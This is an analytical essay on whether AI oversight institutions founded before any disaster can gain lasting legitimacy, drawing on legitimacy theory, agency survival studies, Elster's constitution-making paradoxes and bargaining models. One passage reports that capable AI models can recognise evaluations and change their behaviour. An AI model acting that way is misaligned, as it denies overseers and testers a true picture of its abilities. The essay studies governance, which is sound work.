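# Whether AI oversight institutions built before a crisis can gain durable legitimacy

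## What legitimacy and durability mean for an oversight body

An AI oversight institution is a public or international body with a mandate to test, monitor, set rules for or restrain the development and use of artificial intelligence. Governments have founded several since 2023, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities. These are pre-crisis institutions, meaning that they were founded before any galvanising disaster in their field. A galvanising disaster is a harmful event so visible that it creates broad political demand for new rules or institutions. It is uncertain whether pre-crisis institutions can last and whether people will come to accept their authority.

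Suppose that testers at an AI oversight body find that a company's newest model gives real help with attacks on hospital networks. They ask the company to delay the release, but it dismisses the tests as amateurish and releases the model anyway. A few months later, an election brings in a minister who campaigned against the body as a waste of money. The body was set up before any catastrophe, so voters have no memory of one that shows why it is needed. Why would the next company comply, and who in parliament would defend the testers?

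The political scientist Scharpf (2012), in *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity*, lists three sources of compliance: coercion, rewards, and a belief that the authority has the right to decide. All governments use some coercion and rewards, but Scharpf argues that governments relying mainly on them become oppressive, ineffective and wasteful. A young testing body with few legal powers and a small budget could not rely on them anyway, so it needs others to believe it has the right to decide.

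### Belief in a right to decide

The classic account of legitimacy comes from the German sociologist Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. People obey out of habit, attachment, idealism, or self-interest. Weber thought these motives, even together, were too unreliable to sustain a system of authority, which normally also depends on a belief in its legitimacy. He was thinking mainly of the officials who serve a ruler, so an agency's own staff are among the people who have to believe in it. Modern offices mostly claim what Weber called legal authority, in which people obey the rules and the office those rules create, whoever holds it, and only within the office's scope. A body that a minister set up by announcement, without a statute, has less of this authority.

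In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two kinds of legitimacy that arguments often confuse. An institution has sociological legitimacy when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and normative legitimacy when it actually has that right. "Ruling" here means making rules and attaching costs or benefits to them, which many regulators do without their own police.

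They propose three tests of normative legitimacy, which were written for global bodies but are easy enough to apply to a national one. The institution must not persist in serious injustice, especially violations of basic human rights. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better. And it must not depart grossly from its own stated goals and procedures. An AI testing body that promised independent evaluations and then let companies edit the results would fail the third test, even if it were popular. Conversely, a body can be careful and useful even if hardly anyone believes in it.

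*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) gives a broader sociological definition of legitimacy, as a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by a society's norms and beliefs. Most later research on organisations has followed this definition, according to *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016). Suchman distinguishes pragmatic legitimacy, which comes from the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy, which comes from its approval, and cognitive legitimacy, which an organisation has when people take it for granted. A company that likes government testing because the results reassure its customers gives pragmatic support. Buchanan and Keohane expect such support to be less stable than moral support, because interests change with circumstances and moral commitments can sustain an institution when they do. They argue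 this without measuring it, but it is plausible for an industry whose commercial situation changes every few months.

The best test of a body's legitimacy is therefore an order that the recipient dislikes. Scharpf (2006) argues in *Problem Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that legitimacy beliefs create an obligation to comply even when a policy goes against one's own interests and one could easily avoid the penalty. The need for legitimacy therefore grows with the sacrifice, as Scharpf explains in the later essay. A body needs little legitimacy to ask for early access to a model, but a great deal to ask for a six-month delay to a product worth billions. Its record of friendly cooperation over access is weak evidence that it has enough legitimacy to ask for the delay.

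Acceptance of an institution can rest on how it decides (procedural legitimacy) or on what it achieves (performance legitimacy). These roughly match Scharpf's input legitimacy, "government by the people", and output legitimacy, "government for the people". Scharpf warns against equating output legitimacy with satisfaction. For him, it rests on the argument that the institution's structure generally keeps its policies in the common interest, and even people hurt by its latest decision must find that argument convincing. Independent central banks and regulators rely mostly on output legitimacy. That is difficult for an institution built before a crisis, because it cannot point to the accidents it prevented. Scharpf also does not think that strength in one kind of legitimacy can fully make up for weakness in the other.

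### Whose belief counts

*Whose legitimacy beliefs count?* (Bexell, Jönsson and Stappert, 2021) treats the choice of whom to persuade, inside and outside the organisation, as a key part of how global bodies try to legitimate themselves. An AI oversight body has at least four outside audiences. Legislators approve its funding and can close it. The companies it regulates can hand over models and data promptly, or delay and raise legal objections. Other states can recognise its test results or ignore them. The public matters mostly through the legislators, though Buchanan and Keohane cite the mass protests against the World Trade Organization as a case where mobilised individuals disrupted an institution directly.

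Most of the time, most people do not judge organisations. Deephouse and colleagues sort organisations into four states: accepted, proper, debated and illegitimate. People take an accepted organisation for granted. A proper one has recently passed scrutiny, but its position is less secure because people have questioned it. The new AI bodies are too recent to be taken for granted, so "proper" is about the best status they can hope for in their first years. Deephouse and colleagues also describe a psychological model in which people passively rely on an old judgement until a shock makes them reconsider. A disaster would be such a shock, and it could turn people towards an existing body or against it.

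### Survival, working authority, replacement and existence on paper

Durability means continued existence with working authority. People who discuss whether an institution "lasted" often run together four outcomes that need separate names.

In the simplest sense, an oversight body is durable if it survives with its identity, staff and budget intact. It has working authority if the people it addresses act on its decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration has this authority over medical devices that use machine learning, and can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) counts more than 1,250 such devices that had passed through the agency by early 2025.

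Replacement means that a successor takes over the function. The State Department absorbed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and its work in 1999, as Lewis notes in *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*. Whether a merger preserves a function or effectively ends it depends on who carries out the merger and why. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which follows every Swedish executive agency from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganise agencies to undo the protections their predecessors built in.

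An institution can also exist only on paper, as some international organisations do. The US Office of Technology Assessment is a domestic example. Congress created it in 1972 to give early warning of the effects of new technologies, and it produced about 750 assessments and other papers. In 1995, during a wider drive to shrink government, Congress cut off its funding but never repealed the law that set it up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). The Government Accountability Office, another arm of Congress, later took up part of the work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

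Many members of Congress and outside observers found its reports balanced and authoritative, but their support did not save the agency. Critics called the reports slow, costly and sometimes biased, and said that other bodies could do the job. As late as 2019 the House of Representatives voted $6 million to revive the agency, but the final budget included no money for it.

An institution can also survive when people don't believe it is legitimate. The UN Commission on Human Rights had lost its good reputation because its members included governments notorious for abusing human rights, and Libya chaired it in 2003. Yet Buchanan and Keohane note that the UN was still working out how to reconstitute it at the beginning of 2006. On average, belief in an institution's legitimacy does seem to help it survive. Deephouse and colleagues cite studies of Toronto non-profits and US hospitals in which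 the more legitimate organisations survived at higher rates. However, the Toronto studies measured legitimacy by endorsements and ties to other organisations, and such ties may bring money and allies as well as respect.

### Signs of legitimacy

Researchers cannot directly observe belief in an institution's legitimacy, so they look for the behaviour it should produce. Compliance without force is the obvious sign, but it is easy to misread. Weber warned that people feign loyalty for advantage, or submit because they are weak and have no acceptable alternative. A company may open its models to government testers because it fears a stricter law. Its compliance is evidence of belief only when the request is burdensome and the company could safely refuse.

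Researchers can ask people directly in surveys how much confidence they have in an agency. But Deephouse and colleagues observe that general surveys about specific organisations are relatively rare. Respondents can also answer questions about an agency they have never heard of. Support from rival parties is harder to fake, and it is visible when one of them takes power and leaves the agency's mandate and budget alone.

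The best evidence comes when someone attacks the institution and others defend it against their own interests, for instance when a governing party's own legislators vote against a cut. The form of the attack is also evidence, because critics may say that a body does its job badly or that nobody should be doing that job. Deephouse and colleagues report this distinction between performance challenges and value challenges, and either can threaten an organisation's existence. Buchanan and Keohane add that people who regard a flawed institution as legitimate will press for its reform. An AI agency is therefore in a stronger position when most of its critics propose changing its procedures than when they propose closing it.

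### How researchers measure survival

Survival analysis uses statistical methods to estimate how long things last and what raises or lowers their risk of ending. Its basic quantity, the hazard, is the risk that something that still exists will end at a given moment or, roughly, within the next year. A hazard ratio is the factor by which a feature multiplies that risk. A ratio below 1 means the feature is associated with a lower risk.

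In an invented example, 100 ordinary agencies face a hazard of 10 per cent a year, and 100 protected agencies, whose budgets parliament fixes several years ahead, face a hazard of 5 per cent. The hazard ratio for fixed budgets is therefore 0.5. After one year, 90 ordinary agencies and 95 protected ones remain. After ten years, the figures are about 35 and 60. The ordinary group loses half its agencies within seven years, while the protected group takes about fourteen. The ratio of 0.5 means that, each year, a surviving protected agency is half as likely to close as a surviving ordinary one. Total closures over the decade differ by less than that, with about 40 in the protected group and 65 in the ordinary group.

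The ratio does not prove that the budgets protected the agencies. Parliament may grant these budgets only to agencies that already have supporters in every party, and that support may explain why the agencies survived. Nearly every finding about institutional design has this problem.

Studies of how long agencies last count those still running at the end of the study as having lasted "at least" so many years, because leaving them out would make agencies look more fragile than they are. Studying only agencies that exist today makes agencies look more durable than they are, because it leaves out those that ended early. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62 per cent of US federal agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997. A magazine summary, The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, gives 251 out of 426, or 59 per cent, and includes the Office of Technology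 Assessment among the agencies that ended. A researcher who assumed that an agency survives as long as its statute is in force would have wrongly counted the Office as a survivor.

Agencies seem to be terminated mostly for political reasons. Lewis found that an agency is more likely to be terminated when its opponents gain power. *The Politics of Agency Death* (2015), a study of British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, reports that ministers tended to terminate agencies created by earlier ministers, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to be terminated, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. If this holds for AI bodies, technical competence alone will not protect them from termination.

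### Constitutions and international organisations as comparisons

The AI bodies founded since 2023 are too young for us to estimate their termination hazard from their own records. A quiet start is little reassurance, because Carpenter and Lewis found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that the hazard for US agencies does not simply fall with age. They explain that politicians terminate an agency only after learning about it. Longer records are available only from older kinds of institution.

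Constitutions are a useful comparison for AI oversight bodies because founders write them under uncertainty and historians can date their beginnings and ends. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the first comprehensive study of how long constitutions last, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) concluded that social and political crises endanger constitutions but that some design features substantially lower the risk. International organisations are also a useful comparison because, like AI testing bodies, they issue rules and standards but have little power to enforce them.

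National AI agencies differ greatly from constitutions and international organisations, though. Changing a constitution usually takes a special majority or procedure. Scharpf points out that an ordinary law can revoke a regulator's independence if its policies keep conflicting with what political majorities want. Even that may not be needed, since the US Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by withdrawing its funding, without repealing the law that created it. A country that discards its constitution also needs another basis for government immediately, whereas a country can close its AI agency and carry on as before. International organisations depend on many governments, so the election of one hostile government rarely ends them. A national agency usually answers to a single government, but it can draw legitimacy from the elected parliament and courts behind it. Buchanan and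 Keohane argue that nothing equivalent exists at the global level.

For these reasons, the direction of an effect probably carries over better than its size. If some feature halves the risk for constitutions, that is a reason to look for a similar effect in agencies, but not a good estimate of its size there. Ordinary national agencies, such as those in the American, British and Swedish studies, are more like an AI oversight body than constitutions are.

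Oversight assumes that overseers can evaluate what they oversee, as Rost puts it, but capable AI makes this difficult in a new way. Some US courts use software to predict reoffending, and its workings are a trade secret. Any trained statistician could check its reasoning if the company disclosed it. The most capable recent AI models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and full access to their internals does not solve that problem. Rost rated six governance arrangements and found legitimacy under strain more consistently than the capacity to correct or halt a system. Rost offers this pattern as a hypothesis. The ratings are one analyst's, and the six cases cannot separate the effect of capable AI from that of weak institutional design. Regardless of the ratings, test detection creates a practical problem when a company disputes a finding. A food inspector can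 produce the contaminated sample, while an AI tester may have to defend a test that the model had recognised as a test.

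## Why a crisis helps found institutions and harms their design

A country would ideally write its constitution in a calm period, because the document has to serve people who are not yet born, but countries seldom do. *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster, 1995) examines episodes of constitution-writing in Europe and North America since the 1780s and draws two paradoxes from them. A government that founds an AI oversight body before any disaster avoids the first paradox but runs into the second.

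### Elster's two paradoxes

The first paradox is that countries tend to write constitutions when they are badly placed to write good ones. Drafters legislate mainly for later generations, who have no one there to represent them, so they ought to argue impartially and set aside their own interests. But calls for a new constitution usually come in turbulent times, which stir up passions that crowd out impartial reasoning. Turbulence also gives weight to threats against the drafters from armies, crowds and foreign governments.

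The second paradox is that people may never agree on a constitution in calm times. They rarely want major change badly enough to compromise over it unless a crisis is close, and if they have all the time they need to find a good solution, they may never settle on one.

Elster lists eight circumstances that lead countries to write constitutions: social and economic crisis (the United States in 1787), revolution (France in 1848), the collapse of a regime (Eastern Europe after 1989), fear of such a collapse (France in 1958, with the army close to rebellion), defeat in war (Germany and Japan after 1945), reconstruction after war (France in 1946), the creation of a new state (Poland after the First World War) and liberation from colonial rule. The Canadian political scientist Peter Russell, whom Elster cites, went further, writing that no liberal democracy had achieved comprehensive constitutional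 change outside some "cataclysmic situation", such as revolution, world war, civil war or the threat of break-up. Sweden's undramatic constitution of 1974 is an exception.

France in 1789 shows how turbulence can affect what a constitution says. In early July the king moved more troops close to Versailles, where the constituent assembly was sitting. When the deputies asked him to remove them, he offered to move the assembly to another town instead. The deputies could not accept, because moving would have taken them away from the Paris crowds, their own means of pressure. Then the Bastille fell and the troops left. Radical deputies later insisted on roll-call votes, and lists of those who had opposed radical measures circulated in Paris. Elster thinks the resulting fear did much to defeat proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto. The constitution of 1791 had few checks on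 a majority carried away by passion.

But threats do not always spoil the result. At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, a delegate from Delaware said that the small states might find a foreign ally, and Gouverneur Morris answered that the sword would unite the country if persuasion did not. Yet the constitution they were debating is still in force. Some founders have also acted against their own interests during an upheaval. After the fall of Communism in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel's movement could have swept the first election under majority voting, but it chose proportional representation so that its opponents, including the Communists, would have seats in the assembly that was to write the constitution. Elster, in *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*, adds the example of the German Social Democrats, who put votes for women into the constitution of 1919 although they knew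 it would hurt them in elections.

The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman thinks the best time to write a constitution is just after a revolution. As Jackson summarises his view in *What's in a Name?*, the victors are then still united by what they fought against and have not yet become comfortable incumbents with constituencies to please. She points out that the losers may be in a very different mood. Both Ackerman and Elster argue from cases, and too few constitutions have been written in calm times to show whether turbulence makes constitutions worse on average.

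A crisis can also narrow what drafters think about. Horowitz observes in *Constitution-Making* that drafters usually set out to correct the most recent failure. Iraq had been highly centralised under Saddam Hussein, and the drafters of its 2005 constitution created one of the most decentralised federations in the world. Similarly, an AI oversight body founded after a disaster might be well equipped to prevent a repeat but not a disaster involving a different kind of model or misuse.

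The evidence for the second paradox is weaker than the near-universal link between crises and constitutions suggests. Elster started from existing constitutions and looked at what preceded them, which reveals little about how many crises produced no constitution. The link also depends on how broadly one defines a crisis. Horowitz includes any time when the existing arrangements have proved illegitimate or ineffective. Hardly anyone would replace a constitution that was neither, so counting such times as crises makes the link almost true by definition.

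A lack of urgency delayed Poland's constitution but did not prevent it. Elster cited Poland after 1992, along with Canada after 1982, as a country where constitution-making had failed because nothing made it urgent. Poland later adopted a full constitution in 1997, after eight years of amendments and a provisional "Small Constitution".

Russell's claim does not extend to agencies, since governments have already founded AI bodies without a cataclysm. An agency is much easier to create than a constitution because it leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The second paradox is more likely to apply when a government wants to give the agency real power, such as the power to delay a product, because someone then stands to lose a lot.

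### What delay costs

Elster supports the second paradox with an axiom from the economist John Cross. If people lose nothing by agreeing later, they have no reason to agree on any particular day, so they may never agree.

Suppose two governments want a joint body to test AI models, and each has drafted its own version of the rules. Each would gain 60 under its own version and 40 under its rival's. A government can accept the rival's draft now or hold out for another year, when it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival will give way. Holding out therefore gives it an expected gain of 6, which is 30 per cent of the extra 20. If a year's delay does the government 2 worth of harm, it expects to come out 4 ahead by waiting. But if the delay does 15 worth of harm, because criminals are using AI to shut down hospitals in the meantime, waiting leaves it 9 worse off on average, and it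 does better to accept the rival's draft.

The other government can do the same calculation. When both would lose little by waiting, both hold out, and if neither gives way, they face the same choice a year later. Their combined gain is 100 under either draft, so the dispute adds nothing to it, and together they lose 4 for each year it lasts.

A crisis ends this standoff by making delay more harmful, but it doesn't improve either draft. It may even favour the worse one, because the government that suffers more from delay is likely to concede first, even if its draft is better.

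Delay can also hurt a government in talks among many countries, because the others may go ahead without it. France and Germany threatened to do this to Britain when negotiations over the Single European Act, a 1986 treaty on the common market, got stuck. Founders of an international AI body could try the same approach by letting a first group of states begin and share test results only among members. This would work poorly against a state whose companies build the leading models, because a testing body without that state would have much less to test.

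### The veil of uncertainty

There is also an argument that early founding should be easier. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock pointed out that people who choose general rules for a long future often cannot tell how those rules will affect them. Someone who does not know whether they will be the plaintiff or the defendant in a future lawsuit has reason to want a fair court. This ignorance is now called the veil of uncertainty. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, but Rawls asked readers to imagine not knowing their place in society, while Buchanan and Tullock thought real founders are partly in that position.

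In the example above, suppose neither government can tell which draft will favour it. Each then values both drafts at 50, the average of 60 and 40, and has no reason to hold out for either one. If governments are this uncertain in the early years of a technology, they should found their oversight bodies before it becomes clear who will win and lose.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, a deal becomes easier to enforce but harder to agree on. Each state can punish the other for cheating, which is why political scientists had often argued that a long future helps states cooperate. But they must first agree on the terms, and a long future makes that harder because the state that wins the better terms enjoys them for longer.

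His model has two states and two possible deals. The first state gets x a year from the deal it prefers and y from the other, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second state gets whatever remains of 1. Until one of them concedes, they pay yearly costs of c₁ and c₂ for having no agreement. Both discount the future at a rate r, so a low r means that they care a lot about later years. If they do not settle at once, the average time until they agree is:

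T = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

The wait gets longer as the gap between the two deals grows, and shorter as the costs of having no agreement rise. As the discount rate, r, approaches zero, the wait grows without limit. In Fearon's numerical example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The average wait is one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is about 63 per cent. If the states care more about the future and discount it at 5 per cent, the same formula gives an average wait of two years, and the chance of agreement within a year falls to about 39 per cent.

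Expecting an oversight body to last can make it harder to found, which is a problem for anyone who wants a durable one. In the example of the two governments, suppose a year's delay means a loss of 10. They settle, because the expected gain from holding out is only 6. If they expect the body to last twice as long, the extra 20 becomes an extra 40, the expected gain rises to 12, and they hold out.

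The veil argument and Fearon's model can both be right, because they make different assumptions about what the founders know. Fearon assumes that each state knows which deal it prefers. If it cannot tell, the gap between x and y effectively disappears, and the state has no reason to hold out. In a second version of the model, each state knows how much it loses by going without a deal, but not how much its rival loses. States then hold out partly to show that they can withstand the delay, and those that lose least hold out longest. Agreement is therefore easier when states are unsure of their own future positions, but harder when they are unsure how long their rivals can hold out. Founders of AI bodies are likely to face both kinds of uncertainty.

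Even before a crisis, companies and states can predict how many of the most important AI rules would affect them, so they already know which versions they prefer. A company that trains the largest models knows that a rule based on computing power will apply to it but not to its smaller competitors. A small developer knows that an expensive licensing process will favor companies with large legal departments. A state whose companies lead the field knows that international inspectors would mostly inspect its laboratories.

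Other rules leave them more uncertain about how they will be affected. No company knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused when a dispute over a test reaches an appeal panel, and no party knows who will be in government when the body's second director is appointed. So founders should find it easier to agree early on appeals, appointments and standards of evidence than on which models the body may hold back. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody has tested it on AI bodies.

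A party that thinks its position will improve has a further reason to wait. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads the memo as a decision to continue the arms race, despite its cost, until the Soviet Union gave way. A government that believes it is pulling ahead in AI could put off a treaty for the same reason.

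Fearon offers only a preliminary test of his theory. He notes that border disputes and civil wars, where a settlement would bind for a long time, often drag on, while central banks quickly agree on short-term support for a currency. He also accepts that complexity and domestic politics cause delay. His model allows only two deals. If negotiators can instead split the difference, standard bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement when they know each other's costs, but theory gives no clear prediction when they don't.

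His argument is a reason for caution about easy agreements. When states expect a deal to be unenforceable, they have no reason to bargain hard over it and may sign something vague for political effect. A quick agreement to found a voluntary AI testing body may show only that the parties thought they had little to lose.

### Founding in stages

Jackson responds to Elster's first paradox by questioning whether a country has to write its whole constitution at once. She argues that after a conflict, founders may do better to begin with an interim or partial arrangement and leave the hardest questions for later. Interim rules let government function while the parties gain experience and some trust in the new institutions. They also lower the stakes, because a party that loses an argument now will get another chance.

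South Africa is her strongest case. In late 1993 negotiators who had not been elected for the task agreed on an interim constitution, which took full effect with the first elections under universal adult suffrage in April 1994. It had more than 250 articles and 34 principles that the final constitution had to respect. The newly elected parliament spent two years writing the final text, and the new Constitutional Court found that it fell short of the principles in some respects. Parliament revised the text in about a month and the court approved it. The white minority could accept majority rule more easily because the principles limited what the majority could do with the constitution.

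Staging also helps with the second paradox. Suppose the two governments in the example agree on rules for only the first three years, so that the better draft is worth an extra 5 instead of 20. The expected gain from holding out falls to 1.5. Even if the loss from delay is only 2, it now exceeds that gain, so they settle without a crisis.

For an AI body, the first stage might cover access to models, testing and the publication of results. The founders could also fix a few principles at the start, such as barring companies from editing the findings. A later stage would settle whether the body can delay a model's release, once there are test results and a working relationship to draw on.

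This approach has its own dangers. The political theorist Andrew Arato, whom Jackson cites, warns that a process without definite stages and an end date can turn into a permanent revolution that never establishes any authority. Jackson notes that groups that expect to be stronger later may prefer to keep everything provisional. "Interim" can also be a convenient label. Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq under an interim constitution for most of his time in power.

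South Africa also had advantages that other founders may lack, including a well-organised opposition and leaders willing to restrain themselves. Ginsburg and Bisarya, in *Constitution Makers on Constitution Making*, report that staged processes have become common since the Cold War, but not all have gone smoothly. Nepal adopted an interim constitution in 2007, but its first constituent assembly failed to produce a final one, and a second assembly had to complete it. The editors chose only countries that eventually completed a constitution, seven in all, so the book cannot show how often staging fails.

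The review date is probably the greatest risk for an agency. If its powers expire on that date, its opponents have a scheduled chance to end it just by blocking renewal. This is a serious concern because Lewis found that US agencies are more likely to end when their opponents gain power. A safer design would make the first-stage powers permanent and set a date only for deciding whether to add more. But this would also raise the stakes of the first negotiation, and staging was supposed to keep those stakes low.

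### Elster's advice on time limits, delay and experts

Elster's 1995 essay ends with recommendations, two of which he considers the most important. The first is that special assemblies should write constitutions, because a parliament that writes one tends to favour parliament. The second is that the work should combine private committee sessions with public debates, because total secrecy encourages deals between interests and total publicity encourages grandstanding. More tentatively, he suggests electing the assembly by proportional representation, giving it a single chamber and keeping it away from big cities and soldiers. These tentative suggestions have little to do with founding an agency, but the concern about parliaments is relevant, since a ministry that drafts the statute of an AI body has an interest in keeping control of that body. His three remaining recommendations concern time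 limits, delayed entry into force and experts.

The assembly should work to a time limit, so that no group can get its way by stalling. The limit would supply some of the pressure that a crisis would. But Fearon found that the deadlines trade negotiators set themselves were "largely useless" for getting them to make their final offers. In the Kennedy Round, a set of world trade talks in the 1960s, the key concessions came just before the US government's authority to negotiate ran out in 1967. Congress had set that limit, and the administration had not asked for an extension. Two rounds later, the United States and the European Community let even Congress's deadlines pass while they argued over farm subsidies.

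A binding deadline can do harm. Iraq's constitutional drafters had from early summer 2005 until 15 August to finish their work. Their chairman wanted to use a six-month extension that the interim law allowed, but the US government pressed them to finish. Kurdish and Shia leaders began to leave Sunni representatives out of the discussions. Days before the October referendum, the drafters added an article promising an early round of amendments. A longer deadline may also do harm. Elster and two co-authors later suggested that Czechoslovakia might have survived if it had allowed either three months or ten years for its constitution, instead of two.

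South Africa and Tunisia had a fallback rule under which a draft constitution could go to a referendum if the assembly did not reach the required large majority. As Ginsburg and Bisarya note, this gave the drafters a reason to reach agreement themselves. The law founding an AI body could include a similar rule, so that a standard set of testing requirements takes effect if companies and government have not agreed on requirements by a certain date. The choice of fallback matters because any party that likes it can wait for the deadline instead of negotiating.

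Elster also suggests that a constitution should come into force some time after its adoption, to weaken short-term and partisan motives. He admits that countries in crisis can rarely wait. Founders who act before a crisis can, and this is one of their few clear advantages. For example, if new rules for appointing an AI body's board take effect only after the next election, the parties have to write them without knowing who will make the appointments.

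Delay suits some rules better than others. A technical threshold written today may be useless in three years, and if testing has to wait, companies may release dangerous models before it begins. Opponents could also repeal the law before the body had staff or supporters to defend it. It would make more sense to start testing immediately and delay only the rules on appointments and budgets.

Elster advises keeping the role of experts to a minimum, which looks like a problem for AI bodies because they depend on experts. He argues that solutions tend to be more stable when they rest on political rather than technical considerations, and that lawyers tend to resist the vague wording that opposing parties may need to agree. Horowitz adds that foreign advisers often promote their own countries' institutions. For example, a Norwegian consultant in the Balkans repeatedly recommended Norway's electoral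 system.

But Horowitz also sees a problem with leaving everything to political bargaining. Negotiators trade one clause for another, and the resulting parts may not fit together. He thinks something closer to planning might work better, at least in divided societies. An AI statute could easily have the same problem of mismatched parts. One side might win a requirement that the oversight body test every powerful model, while the other wins a tight limit on its staff, leaving the body with too few people to do the testing.

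Elster was writing about the people who draft founding documents, so his advice applies to decisions about how much risk is acceptable, who may stop a release and who can overrule the body. If specialists settle these questions among themselves before the public is paying attention, they may produce a coherent mandate that no political party feels bound to defend. His advice does not mean that politicians should run the tests, and specialists are still needed at the drafting stage to explain what tests can and cannot detect. Vague wording also does more harm in a regulator's statute than in a constitution's statement of ideals. A phrase such as "serious risk to the public" may win every party's vote, but the first company that the body orders to delay a model will ask a court to define it.

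## How long national constitutions last and why

Elster and Ackerman drew different lessons about turbulence from a handful of famous constitutions. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton assembled a record of nearly every national constitution since the American one took effect in 1789 and looked for features that help a constitution last. Their 2009 book continued the work, but some of its figures and part of its theory differ from the paper's.

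### Lifespans since 1789

The 2007 paper covers 792 constitutions that independent states adopted or brought back between 1789 and 2006. By 2006, states had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. Elkins and colleagues estimate that half of constitutions end by age 18 and that only 19 per cent reach 50. About 7 per cent end before age two. The risk of ending peaks at around ages 10 and 35, and constitutions do not seem to become secure until nearly age 50.

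In their book, Elkins and colleagues put the median lifespan of national constitutions at nineteen years. (The publisher's page for the book lists nine years, which is a misprint.) Thomas Jefferson had proposed that every constitution expire after nineteen years, because he estimated that most of the adults alive at its adoption would be dead by then.

Averages like these depend heavily on what the researcher counts. The 2007 paper gives a mean of about 12 years for Latin America and 32 for Western Europe. Negretto's *Replacing and Amending Constitutions* (2011) gives 29 and 77 years for the same regions. The legal scholar Jones used observed lifespans instead of a model's predictions and found a mean of 43 years for Western Europe and North America together. The 2007 paper counts interim and reinstated constitutions as new ones and treats a suspension as an end, which probably explains part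 of the gap.

Researchers also have to separate amendments from replacements. In the 2007 paper, a change counts as an amendment if the country followed the existing constitution's amendment procedure, and as a replacement if it did not. By this definition, the United States replaced its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, because the founders ignored the Articles' procedure. South Korea has thoroughly revised its constitution by amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. Law and Whalen (2020), in *Constitutional Amendment Versus Constitutional Replacement*, call the distinction "deeply problematic". On average, though, it reflects a real difference. Across 92 features of the text, new constitutions correlate with their predecessors at 0.53, while newly amended constitutions correlate with their earlier versions at 0.98.

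### Constitutions as coordination devices

A court can use the power of the state to enforce a contract, but no outside power enforces a constitution in the same way. If a president ignores it, judges can object, but they have no soldiers to make the president comply. Elkins and colleagues argue, as several political theorists had before them, that a constitution survives when many people can act together to defend it. These people may be ordinary citizens, but they are more likely to be members of the political elite.

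Suppose a president illegally postpones an election, and the trade unions and the employers' federation could each call a protest. If both do, the president backs down and neither loses anything. Otherwise the president prevails and each loses 10, and a group that protested alone loses another 5 through fines and arrests. A group that stays quiet is therefore sure to lose 10, while a group that protests loses either 15 or nothing, depending on the other. Protesting is the better choice only if the other group's chance of joining in is above one in three.

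A written constitution can raise that chance. If it sets the election for the first Sunday in May and the president doesn't hold one, both groups know by Monday that the president has broken it, and each knows that the other knows. If it only requires elections "at reasonable intervals", each may suspect that the other sees no violation. Political scientists call a text that helps people act together in this way a coordination device.

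Elkins and colleagues describe the defenders' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do. But the outcomes they list are closer to those in the example, where protesting is worthwhile if enough others protest. The difference is important for their theory because a clear text can help people who would act if they expected others to join them, but it does little for people who would rather leave the risk to others.

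In this theory, legitimacy protects a constitution by changing what people expect of each other. A union leader who privately dislikes the constitution may still defend it if she thinks everyone else will. If the main groups openly agreed to adopt the constitution, each has some reason to expect the others to defend it.

Brazil's constitution of 1934 barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938. In 1937 he declared it void and replaced it with one that restricted him less. The 1934 constitution was only three years old, and few people were ready to defend it. Mexico's constitution of 1917 also limits presidents to one term, and no president had managed to break the limit when Elkins and colleagues wrote about it. They credit the constitution's great legitimacy. They point out that other countries admired and copied it, but much of the evidence for its legitimacy is the same obedience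 that legitimacy is supposed to explain.

The staff of an AI oversight body would face a similar problem if a minister told them to bury a test result. If the statute requires publication within 60 days and the result is still unpublished on day 61, the staff, the opposition and the press all know someone has broken the law. If the statute requires "appropriate transparency", each of them may wait for somebody else to object.

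### Inclusion, flexibility and specificity

The book describes a constitution as a bargain that the parties may later want to renegotiate. *The Endurance of State Constitutions* (Friedman, 2014) summarises what the parties consider when deciding whether to keep to it: the terms they might get from a new constitution, what would happen to them if they broke the existing one, and whether they could adjust it instead. The book singles out three features that make them more likely to keep it.

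Inclusion means how much a society's groups take part in making the constitution and later in upholding it. Groups that took part are more likely to know what it says and to have a stake in it. When Brazil wrote a new constitution in 1987 and 1988, citizens could submit proposals. The result was unwieldy, at more than 41,000 words, but it has lasted longer than most Latin American constitutions. Burma was at the opposite extreme. By 2007, its military government had picked the drafters, left out the party that had won the last election and moved the assembly to a remote place.

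Flexibility is how easily a country can adjust its constitution, through amendments or new court interpretations. Constitutions need it because the world changes. Germany's constitution of 1871, for example, devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs. But if a majority can change any rule at will, the rules no longer restrain it, so the book recommends a balance between flexibility and restraint.

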